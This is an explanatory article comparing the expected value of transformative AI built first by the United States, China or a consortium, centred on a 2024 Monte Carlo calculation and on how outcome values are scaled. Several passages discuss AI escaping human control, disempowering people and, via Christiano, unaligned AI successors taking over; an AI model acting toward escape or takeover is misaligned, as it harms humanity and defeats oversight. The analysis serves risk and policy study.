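# Comparing the expected value of aligned transformative AI built first by different states, and at different dates

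## The question and the parts of the estimate

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and more than one state hopes to lead in building it. Comparing the expected value of such AI across states and dates means asking how good the future would be, on average, depending on which state built it first and when. The comparison grew out of a policy dispute. Some people want to stop or slow AI development because advanced AI may kill everyone, and others answer that a rival state would then build it first.

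The dispute came to a head in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes him and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) reports that by November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds).

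President Donald Trump took the other side. The United States is ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters, in the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also denied the danger outright: the robots "are not going to be taking over the world", The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying. (He has shifted somewhat since. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, he announced that the two of them agreed on "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little further detail in China's own record of the meeting.)

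Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees with both positions. He called for slower progress so that safety work can keep up in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he rejected a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Even if Hubinger's 10% is right, a government cannot decide from it alone whether to stop. If a rival carried on at the same risk, everyone would still face the same 10%, and the state that stopped would only have given up its say over the result. If the rival grew more careful once nobody was chasing it, the risk would fall. The reply about the rival is also incomplete. To estimate the loss from coming second, a government needs the chance that the rival would be first, the chance that the rival would keep control of what it built, and some measure of how much worse the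 rival's success would be than its own.

The premise that the rival would get there first is itself a disputed estimate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and thirteen to fourteen behind if Chinese laboratories could not closely follow American ones. On those figures, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the United States would not necessarily lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most advocates of a pause want a mutual one, and that the campaign group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China would sign too. Evaluating that proposal also requires an estimate of how likely China is to sign and then comply.

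### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. AI that could outperform people in a wide range of jobs might qualify, but a better search engine would not. Most readers pictured something much smaller than the definition requires, so Open Philanthropy later charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

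The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of such definitions, objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. This is a problem here because the estimate needs a date, and a revolution takes decades. Open Philanthropy suggests one way to choose a date when it remarks that the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been almost certain by 1810, with most of it still to come. By analogy, the relevant date is when somebody first has the AI that will bring the change, even if daily life is much the same as the year before.

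An *aligned outcome* is a future in which transformative AI does what the people who direct it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Researchers often apply "aligned" to an AI's aims alone, so that a system that tries to do what its operator wants is aligned even when it misreads an instruction. An aligned outcome also requires the system to succeed. Some writers instead use "aligned" for AI that pursues what is actually good for humanity, and mixing the two uses causes much confusion. If a government wants to read every message in the country and jail its critics, and an AI helps it do so without error, the outcome is aligned but bad. A cruel enough regime could produce an aligned outcome that many people would rank below extinction.

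A *developer* is the state, or group of states, under whose authority people first build transformative AI. If a private company in California builds it first, the developer is the United States. If ten governments build it first in a joint laboratory, the developer is the group. This convention assumes that a state can direct what its companies build, which is open to doubt. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) goes further and questions the assumption that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

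*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that building transformative AI ends in extinction or an equally complete loss of humanity's future. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, Common Dreams reports. Such figures can also depend on a guess about when transformative AI will arrive, so they need some care before they go into a calculation. Hubinger's estimate, which is above 10%, covers only the next decade. Someone who shared it, gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in that decade, and thought no lesser AI could kill everyone would have to put catastrophe risk above 20%, because extinction could happen only in the half of cases where transformative AI arrives.

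*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of £100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £25, the same as a certain £25. Expected value doesn't account for how widely the results vary, so anyone who would accept a lower average to avoid the worst case needs another criterion as well.

### The formula

For each developer *s* and each date *t*, multiply the chance that *s* is first at *t* by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the value of the future that results. Then add up the products:

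**EV = Σ P(s, t) × [1 − c(s, t)] × V(s, t)**

EV is the expected value, and Σ is the instruction to add up over every pairing of a developer with a date.

P(s, t) is the probability that developer *s* is the first to build transformative AI and does so at date *t*. These probabilities sum to one if someone is certain to build it eventually. Otherwise, the expected value needs an extra term, which is the probability that nobody ever builds it times the value of that world. Advocates of a permanent ban in effect claim that this term could be large.

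c(s, t) is the catastrophe risk when *s* builds the AI at *t*, so 1 − c(s, t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The risk carries both labels because it can differ between developers and can change with time. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds. In his view the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei argued in September.

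V(s, t) is the value of the future if state *s* builds the AI at date *t* and no catastrophe follows. The scale sets extinction at 0 and the *reference outcome* at 1, so the catastrophic cases add nothing to the sum. A calculation published in July 2024 assigns numbers to quantities of this kind for the United States and China.

V is an average over everything that might happen after a success, from a generous government to a vicious one. It also has to account for the possibility that being first makes little lasting difference. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. If a rival catches up within months, the value of the first developer's success is the value of a world with two powers in it. V also includes partial loss of control, in which people survive with less say over their own affairs, as an outcome of lower value,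 because catastrophe risk covers only complete loss.

Two imaginary states, A and B, show how the parts combine. The numbers are invented, and A's success is the reference outcome.

| First developer | Chance of being first | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value of the resulting future | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.420 |
| State B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.588 |

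An expected value of 0.588 is as good as a gamble with a 58.8% chance of A's success and a 41.2% chance of extinction. Of the 0.412 shortfall from 1, catastrophe accounts for 0.34 (0.6 × 0.3 plus 0.4 × 0.4) and the lower value of B's success for only 0.072. A reader who accepted these inputs and cared most about keeping B from winning would be focusing on the smaller part of the shortfall. With other inputs, the lower value of B's success could be the larger part.

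The table has no dates, but each row can represent an average over several dates. A's 0.6 chance of being first might consist of a 0.3 chance of being first in 2030, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 0.3 chance of being first in 2035, with a 20% risk. Multiplying each 0.3 by the corresponding chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 0.18 and 0.24, which again add up to 0.42.

The values in the table also depend on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist count. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and on this view such deaths are a strong reason to want the benefits of AI early. On an *impersonal view*, the interests of future people count too. Extinction then means the loss of every later generation as well as the present one, so even a small reduction in catastrophe risk can justify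 a long delay.

### Three separate questions

People who argue over which state should build transformative AI are often answering different questions, and the same person may switch between questions without noticing.

*Whose success would be better?* This question compares V. It assumes that each state keeps control of its AI, and concerns what each would do with it. Anthropic's claim that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules and norms that govern it is mostly about this question. Anthropic sells AI and has a commercial interest in American leadership, which is a reason to look for the argument behind the claim. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

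*Who is more likely to keep control?* This part of the estimate compares the states' catastrophe risk, so a state's intentions matter only as far as they affect how careful it is. In Amodei's view, the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. A democracy in a hurry could do badly on all three, while an autocracy could do well or could hide its failures until it was too late. It is consistent to believe that state A would use aligned AI better and that state B is less likely to lose control of its AI.

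To decide what one state should do, we have to calculate the whole sum once for each available action, because an action can change every quantity in it. State A in the table has the better outcome if it succeeds and the lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose that A stands aside, so that B is certain to be first, and that B takes more care because it is no longer in a race. If B's catastrophe risk falls from 40% to 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is higher than the 0.588 from racing. If the risk falls only to 20%, the expected value is 0.56, and A should race. The break-even point is a risk of 16%. Standing aside can therefore be A's better choice even though A is the safer builder and its success would be better, depending on how much B reduces its risk when it isn't in a race.

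Most real proposals concern milder options than withdrawal. Suppose A keeps building but waits until 2035, when its catastrophe risk is 20% instead of the average 30%. If its chance of being first stays at 60%, the expected value rises from 0.588 to 0.648. The gain shrinks if waiting lowers that chance, and disappears if the chance falls to about 44%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. With these invented numbers, waiting would raise the expected value even if it made B considerably more likely to overtake A. If B's success were worth 0.2 instead of 0.7, the gain would disappear once A's chance of being first fell to about 51%.

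## A published calculation for the United States and China

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, filled in most of the formula for one pair of states, the United States and China. The post appeared on 2 July 2024, under a pseudonym, and takes the form of a dialogue between two invented characters: Abdullah, who favours a pause, and Benjamin, who worries about China. When Abdullah says he would rather not race to be the first to kill everyone, Benjamin accuses him of treating a plausible disaster as a certain one. The rest of the post is the answer that niplav wishes people in Abdullah's position would give, which is to estimate every quantity and do the sum. The result surprised niplav, who had expected the opposite: racing China came out slightly better than not racing.

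The calculation compares two branches. In the race branch, both states build as fast as they can and either may be first. In the no-race branch, the United States doesn't build and China builds alone. As niplav first describes this branch, the American government tries to dissuade other countries from building transformative AI, possibly using force, and keeps researching alignment and sharing results that would help others keep control. But the calculation for this branch includes no chance that the dissuasion works, so China always builds. A separate test later in the post adds a chance that China joins an international consortium.

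### The inputs

niplav compared the two branches by Monte Carlo sampling, using the Python library squigglepy. This method draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats the process, in this case 100,000 times. The average of the results is an estimate of the expected value, and their spread measures how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters.

Each input is therefore a range of possible numbers with a probability attached to each part of it.

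| Who builds transformative AI | Mean catastrophe risk | Distribution of the risk | Mean value if no catastrophe follows | Standard deviation of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first in a race | 10% | beta(2, 18) | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| China, first in a race | 20% | beta(1.5, 6) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| China, alone | 15% | beta(1.06, 6) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| International consortium | 2% | beta(2, 96) | 1.00 | 0.10 |

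A beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, so it suits an uncertain probability. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which for beta(2, 18) is 2/20, or 10%. For a given mean, larger parameters make the distribution narrower. The standard deviation works out to about 7 percentage points for the American risk and about 14 for the Chinese risk in a race. niplav deliberately made the Chinese range wider, not knowing how competent China's government and engineers are. China's mean risk is higher because the alignment problem seemed to get less attention there. It falls by five points when China builds alone, because niplav expects a state that isn't racing to be less reckless.

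The values follow normal distributions (bell curves), so about two-thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean. For a Chinese success in a race, that range is 0.3 to 1.3. About 5% of draws from the Chinese distribution are below zero (calculated from the distribution), representing futures worse than extinction. For an American success, the share below zero is under one in ten thousand.

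The consortium's success is the reference outcome, with a mean value of 1. niplav calls the consortium MAGIC, for "multinational exclusive AGI consortium" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), and doesn't claim that its future would be the best possible or even acceptable. niplav also ranks an American success without a race, placing it between the consortium's success and an American success in a race, but gives it no number because neither branch contains it.

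Each arrival date is drawn from one of two bell curves, with a 70% chance of using the earlier curve and a 30% chance of using the later one.

| Developer | Early cluster (70%) | Late cluster (30%) | Overall mean (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, racing | 2035, standard deviation 5 years | 2060, standard deviation 20 years | 2042.5 |
| China, racing | 2036, standard deviation 5 years | 2061, standard deviation 20 years | 2043.5 |
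| China, alone | 2040, standard deviation 5 years | 2065, standard deviation 20 years | 2047.5 |
| International consortium | 2055, standard deviation 5 years | 2080, standard deviation 20 years | 2062.5 |

niplav guessed the intervals between the rows, assuming that China is about one year behind the United States, that China would take four years longer if nobody was racing it, and that the consortium would take 20 years longer than a racing United States. The sample means in the post are 2044 for the United States and 2043 for China, which puts China first despite the assumed lag, and niplav admits not knowing why. The medians are in the right order, at 2037 for the United States and 2038 for China.

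### Racing compared with standing aside

The simulation draws the risk and the value independently, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Anyone can therefore check the main results by hand:

- United States first in a race: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- China first in a race: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- China alone: 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225
- International consortium: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

The no-race branch involves only China. The value of the race branch is an average of 0.855 and 0.64, weighted by how likely each state is to build transformative AI first.

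For the race branch, niplav reports a mean of 0.754, a median of 0.777 and a variance of 0.123. The no-race branch has a mean of 0.722, a median of 0.708 and a variance of 0.161. The mean is about 0.03 higher with racing, equivalent to cutting the risk of extinction by three percentage points in a world otherwise sure of the reference outcome. With 100,000 draws, the sampling error in each mean is typically only about 0.001, so the gap comes from the inputs.

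The post prints the race mean, 0.754, under the name `non_race_val`, the variable for the no-race branch, which may confuse readers of the code. The hand calculation shows that 0.722 is the no-race mean, since it matches the value for China alone. Further down, the post prints 0.754 again under the correct name, `race_val`. Some other variable names change from line to line, so the code wouldn't run as printed, but the published means agree with the stated inputs.

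The post doesn't give the share of races that the United States wins, but the race mean implies it. If *p* is that share, then 0.855*p* + 0.64(1 − *p*) = 0.754, so *p* = 0.114 ÷ 0.215, or about 53%. Calculating the share directly from the two date distributions also gives 53%.

This is close to even odds, although niplav gave the United States a one-year lead. The simulation draws a date for each state separately and counts the earlier one as the winner. If the American draw is 2038 and the Chinese draw is 2033, China wins by five years. A one-year difference between the means has little effect when the draws scatter by five or even 20 years. niplav acknowledges in the post that drawing the dates separately isn't quite right, because much of the scatter comes from uncertainty about how hard transformative AI is to build, and that difficulty would be much the same for both states.

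Racing still has a higher expected value than letting China build alone. Compared with that baseline, an American win in the race adds 0.13 and a Chinese win subtracts 0.08, and the two outcomes are nearly equally likely.

The branches also differ in spread. niplav points out that neither *stochastically dominates* the other, meaning that each is more likely than the other to exceed some levels of value. The no-race branch has more draws above the reference outcome, and the two have about the same share below zero. Someone who cared mainly about the chance of an exceptionally good future could therefore prefer not to race, despite the lower average.

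The published variances are smaller than the real uncertainty, though. Each draw multiplies the value of success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a draw with a 10% risk and a value of 1 is recorded as 0.9, although such a world would end up at either 1 or 0. Simulating whether catastrophe occurs in each draw, at that draw's risk, would leave both means unchanged but raise the variance from 0.123 to about 0.23 in the race branch and from 0.161 to about 0.26 in the no-race branch (own calculation).

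The catastrophe risks in the table differ from niplav's own estimates. A footnote gives a personal estimate of about 55%, where the table has 10% for the United States in a race. In a later reply to a reader, niplav said the post was meant to take the median reader's perspective, and gave updated personal figures of about 60% overall, mostly from race scenarios, and about 45% without a race. With the updated figures, if the risk is 60% for either state in a race and the values stay the same, the race branch works out to about 0.35 and the no-race branch to about 0.47. On this calculation, niplav's own risk estimates reverse the published result in favour of racing.

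### The consortium test

In the calculation so far, the United States has only two options, one of which is to let China build alone. Abdullah then asks what would happen if the United States used its decision not to race as an opening for diplomacy. It might try to persuade its allies and China to join the consortium, for example by showing them "model organisms" of alignment failure, which are AI systems that researchers have deliberately made to fail so they can study how failure happens.

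If the attempt succeeds, the result is worth 0.98. If it fails, China builds alone because the United States has still stood aside, and the result is worth 0.72. A 10% chance of success therefore gives an expected value of 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.75, slightly below that of the race branch. niplav ran the simulation with 10% and 20% chances of success.

| Policy | Mean | Median | Variance |
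|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.123 |
| Stand aside, no consortium | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.161 |
| Stand aside, 10% chance of a consortium | 0.748 | 0.763 | not published |
| Stand aside, 20% chance of a consortium | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.141 |

From these runs, niplav concludes that advocating a consortium is better than racing if it has at least a 20% chance of success. But 20% is the higher of the two values tested, and the break-even chance is lower. Dividing the shortfall of a failed negotiation relative to racing by the gain from a successful one, (0.754 − 0.722) ÷ (0.98 − 0.722), works out to about 12%. A straight line between the two published medians also crosses the race median at about 12%.

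At the end of the dialogue, Benjamin says that a 10% chance of success "doesn't sound crazy" but that he can't believe 20%, so he leaves unconvinced. With the break-even at 12%, he would need to raise his estimate by only a couple of points to change his mind.

The result also depends on what follows a failed negotiation. In the test, failure leaves China building alone. If the United States could return to racing on the same terms as before, failure would be worth 0.754, and any chance of a consortium would make the attempt worthwhile. Several readers objected that advocates of an international project want something closer to this second case. niplav replied that the analysis was aimed at people who favour stopping unilaterally, and that it would be useful to know whether those people were right.

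The consortium's 20-year delay costs nothing in this sum. Its success is worth 1 whether it comes in 2040 or 2080.

### What the calculation leaves out

niplav is open about much of what is missing. The model has only two states, for simplicity, although the post adds that the list of serious contenders is short anyway. Without a race, China is certain to be first. A reader pointed out that China might also slow down if the United States did. niplav agreed, and added another possibility, that the United States could go more slowly and still have a better than even chance of being first, but didn't know how to build either into the model. The same goes for game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others will choose. Another reader argued that if both states would prefer a slow pace, each may race only because it expects the other to, and a sum that treats the rival's behaviour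 as fixed can't capture that. niplav regretted leaving this out.

The two branches also reach transformative AI at different times, and the expected values don't include the effect of this difference. The post treats the extra years before transformative AI arrives as a separate consideration. niplav thinks lives afterwards will probably be far better than lives now, which would be a reason not to wait. But niplav isn't certain, and mentions the Neolithic revolution as a change that may have made life worse for the people who lived through it.

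The post describes the extra time without a race as a few years. In the simulation it averages about twelve years (arithmetic), three times the four-year difference between China's date in a race and its date alone. This is again because the simulation draws the dates separately. The race ends at the earlier of two widely scattered dates, which averages around 2035, while the date for China alone averages 2047.5.

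The shape of the value distributions is also in doubt. niplav suspects that the value of the whole future could be *heavy-tailed*, with a small chance of a value far more extreme than usual, but wasn't sure whether the long tail would be on the good side or the bad side, and settled for bell curves. Benjamin would prefer lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail and never fall below zero. Switching to lognormals with the same means wouldn't change the comparison of averages, because only the means enter the product. It would change the medians and variances, and it would rule out futures worse than extinction. Someone who came to believe in a long tail would probably revise the means as well.

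### The dates of 2024

The post bases its dates on the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 her median for the first year in which anyone could afford to train transformative AI was 2052. By 2024 she had moved it to 2037, and niplav gave the American distribution about that median, though niplav personally expected the technology about five years sooner. Cotra's newer figure may come from *AI Timelines*, a discussion between three researchers in which she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The other two, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, gave 4 and 40 years, so if this was the source, niplav used the middle of three very different forecasts.

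Many forecasts have since moved earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of Cotra's 2020 work, judges that its central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although most of its disputed assumptions held up well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone differs from transformative AI, so the comparison is loose, but the 2024 calculation gives the United States only about a 5% chance of reaching transformative AI between the post's publication and the end of 2027 (arithmetic).

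*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026, disputes such short timelines. It argues that the forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks, and that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show AI can handle only much shorter tasks when the work is messy. If this is right, niplav's dates may be more accurate than Lifland and colleagues' forecast would suggest.

Whichever forecast is right, moving every date in the calculation eight years earlier would not change the 0.754 or the 0.722. The dates affect the result only by determining which state is first, and that depends on the gap between the two states and on how widely their dates vary. If the two dates were still drawn independently, but only from the early clusters and with a standard deviation of one year instead of five, the same one-year lead would give the United States about 76% of the wins and raise the race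 mean to about 0.80 (arithmetic).

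## Why extinction is fixed at zero

The 2024 calculation gives racing a value of 0.754 and standing aside a value of 0.722, on a scale where niplav set extinction at 0 and the success of an international consortium at 1. Racing is therefore about three-quarters of the way from extinction to the consortium's success. Any outcome better than extinction could have been set at 1. The choice of zero needs more defence because it determines how the calculation values catastrophes, some of which may be better or worse than extinction.

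### A scale with two free points

Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and boils at 100, or 32 and 212 in Fahrenheit. The choice of scale doesn't affect which of two days was warmer, or whether Tuesday's temperature was halfway between Monday's and Wednesday's.

The values in an expected-value sum can also be rescaled and shifted. If we replace each value *u* with *au* + *b*, using the same positive number *a* and the same number *b* throughout, each option's expected value becomes *a* times the old one, plus *b*, because the probabilities of its possible results sum to one. Since *a* is positive, the best option is still the best.

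In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this is the only freedom. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. If someone's preferences satisfy a few conditions, some set of values will rank the lotteries by expected value in the order the person prefers them. Any other set that does so is a rescaling of the first with *a* above 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the technical phrase "unique up to positive affine transformation" for this.

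Changing the relative spacing between the values, however, can change which option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet is worth 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but carrying the umbrella drops from halfway up the scale to a third of the way up. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it.

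Only the relative sizes of the gaps between values are therefore meaningful. The reference entry *Utility function* illustrates this with ice cream: if the gap between vanilla and chocolate is 60% as large as the gap between no ice cream and vanilla, that ratio stays the same under any permitted rescaling. In the 2024 calculation, the 0.8 for a Chinese success in a race likewise means that the gap between extinction and that success is 80% as large as the gap between extinction and the consortium's success.

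### What a value of 0.8 commits someone to

*No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), who write for the research organisation Forethought, uses gambles to define what it means for one future to be, say, 80% as good as another. It calls a future close to the best that humanity could achieve "eutopia". On this definition, eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if people should prefer a gamble with a 50% chance of eutopia and a 50% chance of extinction soon to getting the other future for certain. If the gamble and the certain future are equally good, the other future is worth exactly half as much as eutopia.

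Any other future can be valued by comparing it with a gamble between the reference outcome and extinction. The future's value is the probability of the reference outcome that makes the gamble exactly as good as getting that future for certain. Anyone who gives a Chinese success in a race a value of 0.8 should therefore be indifferent between that success and a gamble with an 80% chance of the consortium's success and a 20% chance that everybody dies.

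Many people would say that a world led by the Chinese government is less than 80% as good as one led by an international consortium, but fewer of them would accept a 20% chance of extinction to get the consortium instead. Anyone who refuses that trade has to value the Chinese success above 0.8, however much they dislike the government.

The definition works only for people whose preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions. They must be able to rank any two prospects or call them equally good, which rules out someone who thinks that extinction and permanent dictatorship can't be compared. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. They must be willing to accept some sufficiently small risk of extinction in return for a better future. Someone who would never accept any such risk has no number on this scale for the futures in between. If they prefer one future to another, they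 must still prefer it when each comes with the same added chance of extinction. This last condition justifies estimating the value of a success first and then multiplying it by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the results can be hard to accept. If a wonderful future is worth less than 0.6 on their scale, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to getting the wonderful future for certain, which strikes many people as mad. Those people can reject the low value without rejecting the definition of the scale, because their reluctance to gamble is evidence that they think the wonderful future is worth more than 0.6.

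The top of Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale is the best feasible future, while the top of niplav's is the consortium's success, which may fall well short of that. Because both scales put extinction at zero, multiplying by a constant converts values from one to the other. If the consortium's success were worth 0.1 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, racing would be worth 0.0754 and standing aside 0.0722, so racing would still be ahead by the same proportion.

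### The term that disappears

Written out in full, the expected value of a developer's attempt has two parts. With *c* for the catastrophe risk, *V* for the value of success and *E* for the value of extinction, it is:

**(1 − c) × V + c × E**

Setting *E* to 0 removes the second part and leaves the product that the 2024 calculation uses. This doesn't require a separate estimate of how bad extinction is, because the other outcomes are already valued relative to it.

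With extinction fixed at zero, comparisons depend only on the ratios between values. Suppose China would build transformative AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe and its success is worth 0.8, as in niplav's race branch. An American success is worth 0.95, so the Chinese one is about 84% as good. The American attempt is better if its chance of avoiding catastrophe is more than about 84% of China's 80%, which works out to a risk below about 33%. Doubling both values would leave this limit unchanged.

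The simple product is wrong on any scale where extinction isn't zero. Suppose the choice is between an American attempt with a 10% risk of extinction and a certain Chinese success. On niplav's scale the American attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, more than the Chinese success at 0.8. If we add 10 to every value, extinction is worth 10, the American success 10.95 and the Chinese success 10.8. This rescaling is permitted and shouldn't change which option is better. But the simple product now gives the American attempt 0.9 × 10.95 = 9.855, which is less than 10.8. The full formula includes the extinction term, 0.1 × 10, and gives 10.855, which is more than 10.8.

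The product wrongly set the value of extinction at 0 on a scale where it was 10. This made extinction look more than ten times as bad, relative to either success, as before.

A shift in the other direction makes people too reckless. If the American risk is raised to 20%, the gamble on American success is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so a certain Chinese success, worth 0.8, is better. But if we subtract 0.5 from every value, the simple product gives 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 for the gamble and 0.3 for the certain success, and the gamble wrongly wins. Anyone who sets zero at the present state of the world, as people naturally do when they talk about gains and losses, risks this second mistake. Extinction is a large negative number on that scale, and leaving it out treats a catastrophe as no worse than the world staying as it is.

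### Multiplying by minus one

Setting the consortium's success at 1 and extinction at 0 assumes that the consortium's success is better than extinction. niplav acknowledges this assumption, is "anxiously uncertain" about it, and adds that "the whole thing is symmetric under multiplication with -1". The assumption still matters, because multiplying every value by -1 reverses the ranking.

If the consortium's success is worse than extinction, and every other value in the calculation also changes sign, then the new averages are the old ones with their signs reversed, and no new simulation is needed.

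| Outcome | Mean value as published | Mean value with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium builds transformative AI | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Race | 0.754 | −0.754 |
| China builds alone | 0.722 | −0.722 |
| Certain extinction | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are symmetric, but the advice is reversed, and a higher risk of catastrophe now counts in a policy's favor. Certain extinction ranks first, followed by letting China build alone, then racing, then the consortium.

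Reversing every sign would also rank a Chinese success above the consortium's, because the Chinese success would have the less negative value. Few people who fear the future would agree with that ranking. Someone who thought even a cautious international project would end in something worse than extinction would probably expect a hurried national one to do at least as badly, so they would need new values for every row.

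Being unsure of the sign affects the ranking less than being certain that it is negative. Suppose someone is 75% confident in the published values and gives the other 25% to their exact opposites. Each average shrinks by half, to 0.377 for racing and 0.361 for standing aside, but racing still ranks higher, as it would at any confidence above 50%. That threshold rises if bad futures are worse than good futures are good. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reports a personal estimate, from draft work, that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. If the same multiples applied to whole futures, racing would rank higher only at a confidence above 80% for a multiple of four, or 91% for a multiple of ten (arithmetic).

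### People who live on under AI rule

Catastrophe risk includes more than extinction. An AI that escaped human control might leave people alive but permanently take away their power to make any important decisions.

MacAskill groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as having roughly zero value, and so does much of the writing on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument before criticising it. One premise of that argument is that the outcomes a misaligned superhuman AI would aim for are probably about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, because useful goals that aren't that bad seem hard to find when nobody knows how to make an AI pursue human goals.

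The premise concerns what the AI would do with everything it controls. Whether the survivors add noticeable value depends on how much a person cares about scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, confined to the solar system. In an illustrative table, they value it at 0.8 if there is a limit on how good a future can be, and at 0.0001 if there is no limit, because the accessible universe could hold so much more. A few billion people living comfortably under an AI's protection would be fewer and less free. On the view without a limit, their lives are worth so little compared with the best feasible future that zero is a good approximation. On the view with a limit, they could be worth a substantial fraction of 1, and someone who counts only people alive today might rate the outcome higher still, if the AI treated them well.

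The sum can include these survivors as long as they are counted only once. Say a 15% catastrophe risk consists of a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of survival under AI rule, and that survival is worth 0.3. Survival then contributes 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the expected value. The total is the same whether the catastrophe risk stays at 15% and catastrophe is given an average value of 0.1, or the risk is lowered to 10% and the survivors are included among the futures that *V* averages.

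Published risk estimates measure different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is his estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Other forecasters estimate the chance of any permanent loss of control, which should be higher. Using a loss-of-control estimate in a calculation that scores every catastrophe as zero will overstate the loss for anyone who thinks survival under AI rule has some value.

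### AI successors whose lives have value

Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of extinction requires that the human population falls to zero and that no morally valuable successor replaces it. An AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with flourishing digital beings wouldn't have caused extinction in their sense.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes an earlier post on the subject by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. With aligned AI at 1 and extinction at 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's rule must be worth more than that. Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would qualify. His rough guess is that unaligned AIs, flourishing on their own terms, would recover about 25% of the expected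 value lost by failing at alignment, though he says more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

Christiano's argument starts from the golden rule, which many people think applies to strangers and perhaps even to aliens. If humans could keep the universe for themselves only by running a serious risk of destroying all its value, the decent thing might be to let somebody else have it. Christiano finds this very persuasive for a civilisation that evolved as ours did and might have been us, but the argument is weaker for an AI that a company trained to do office work.

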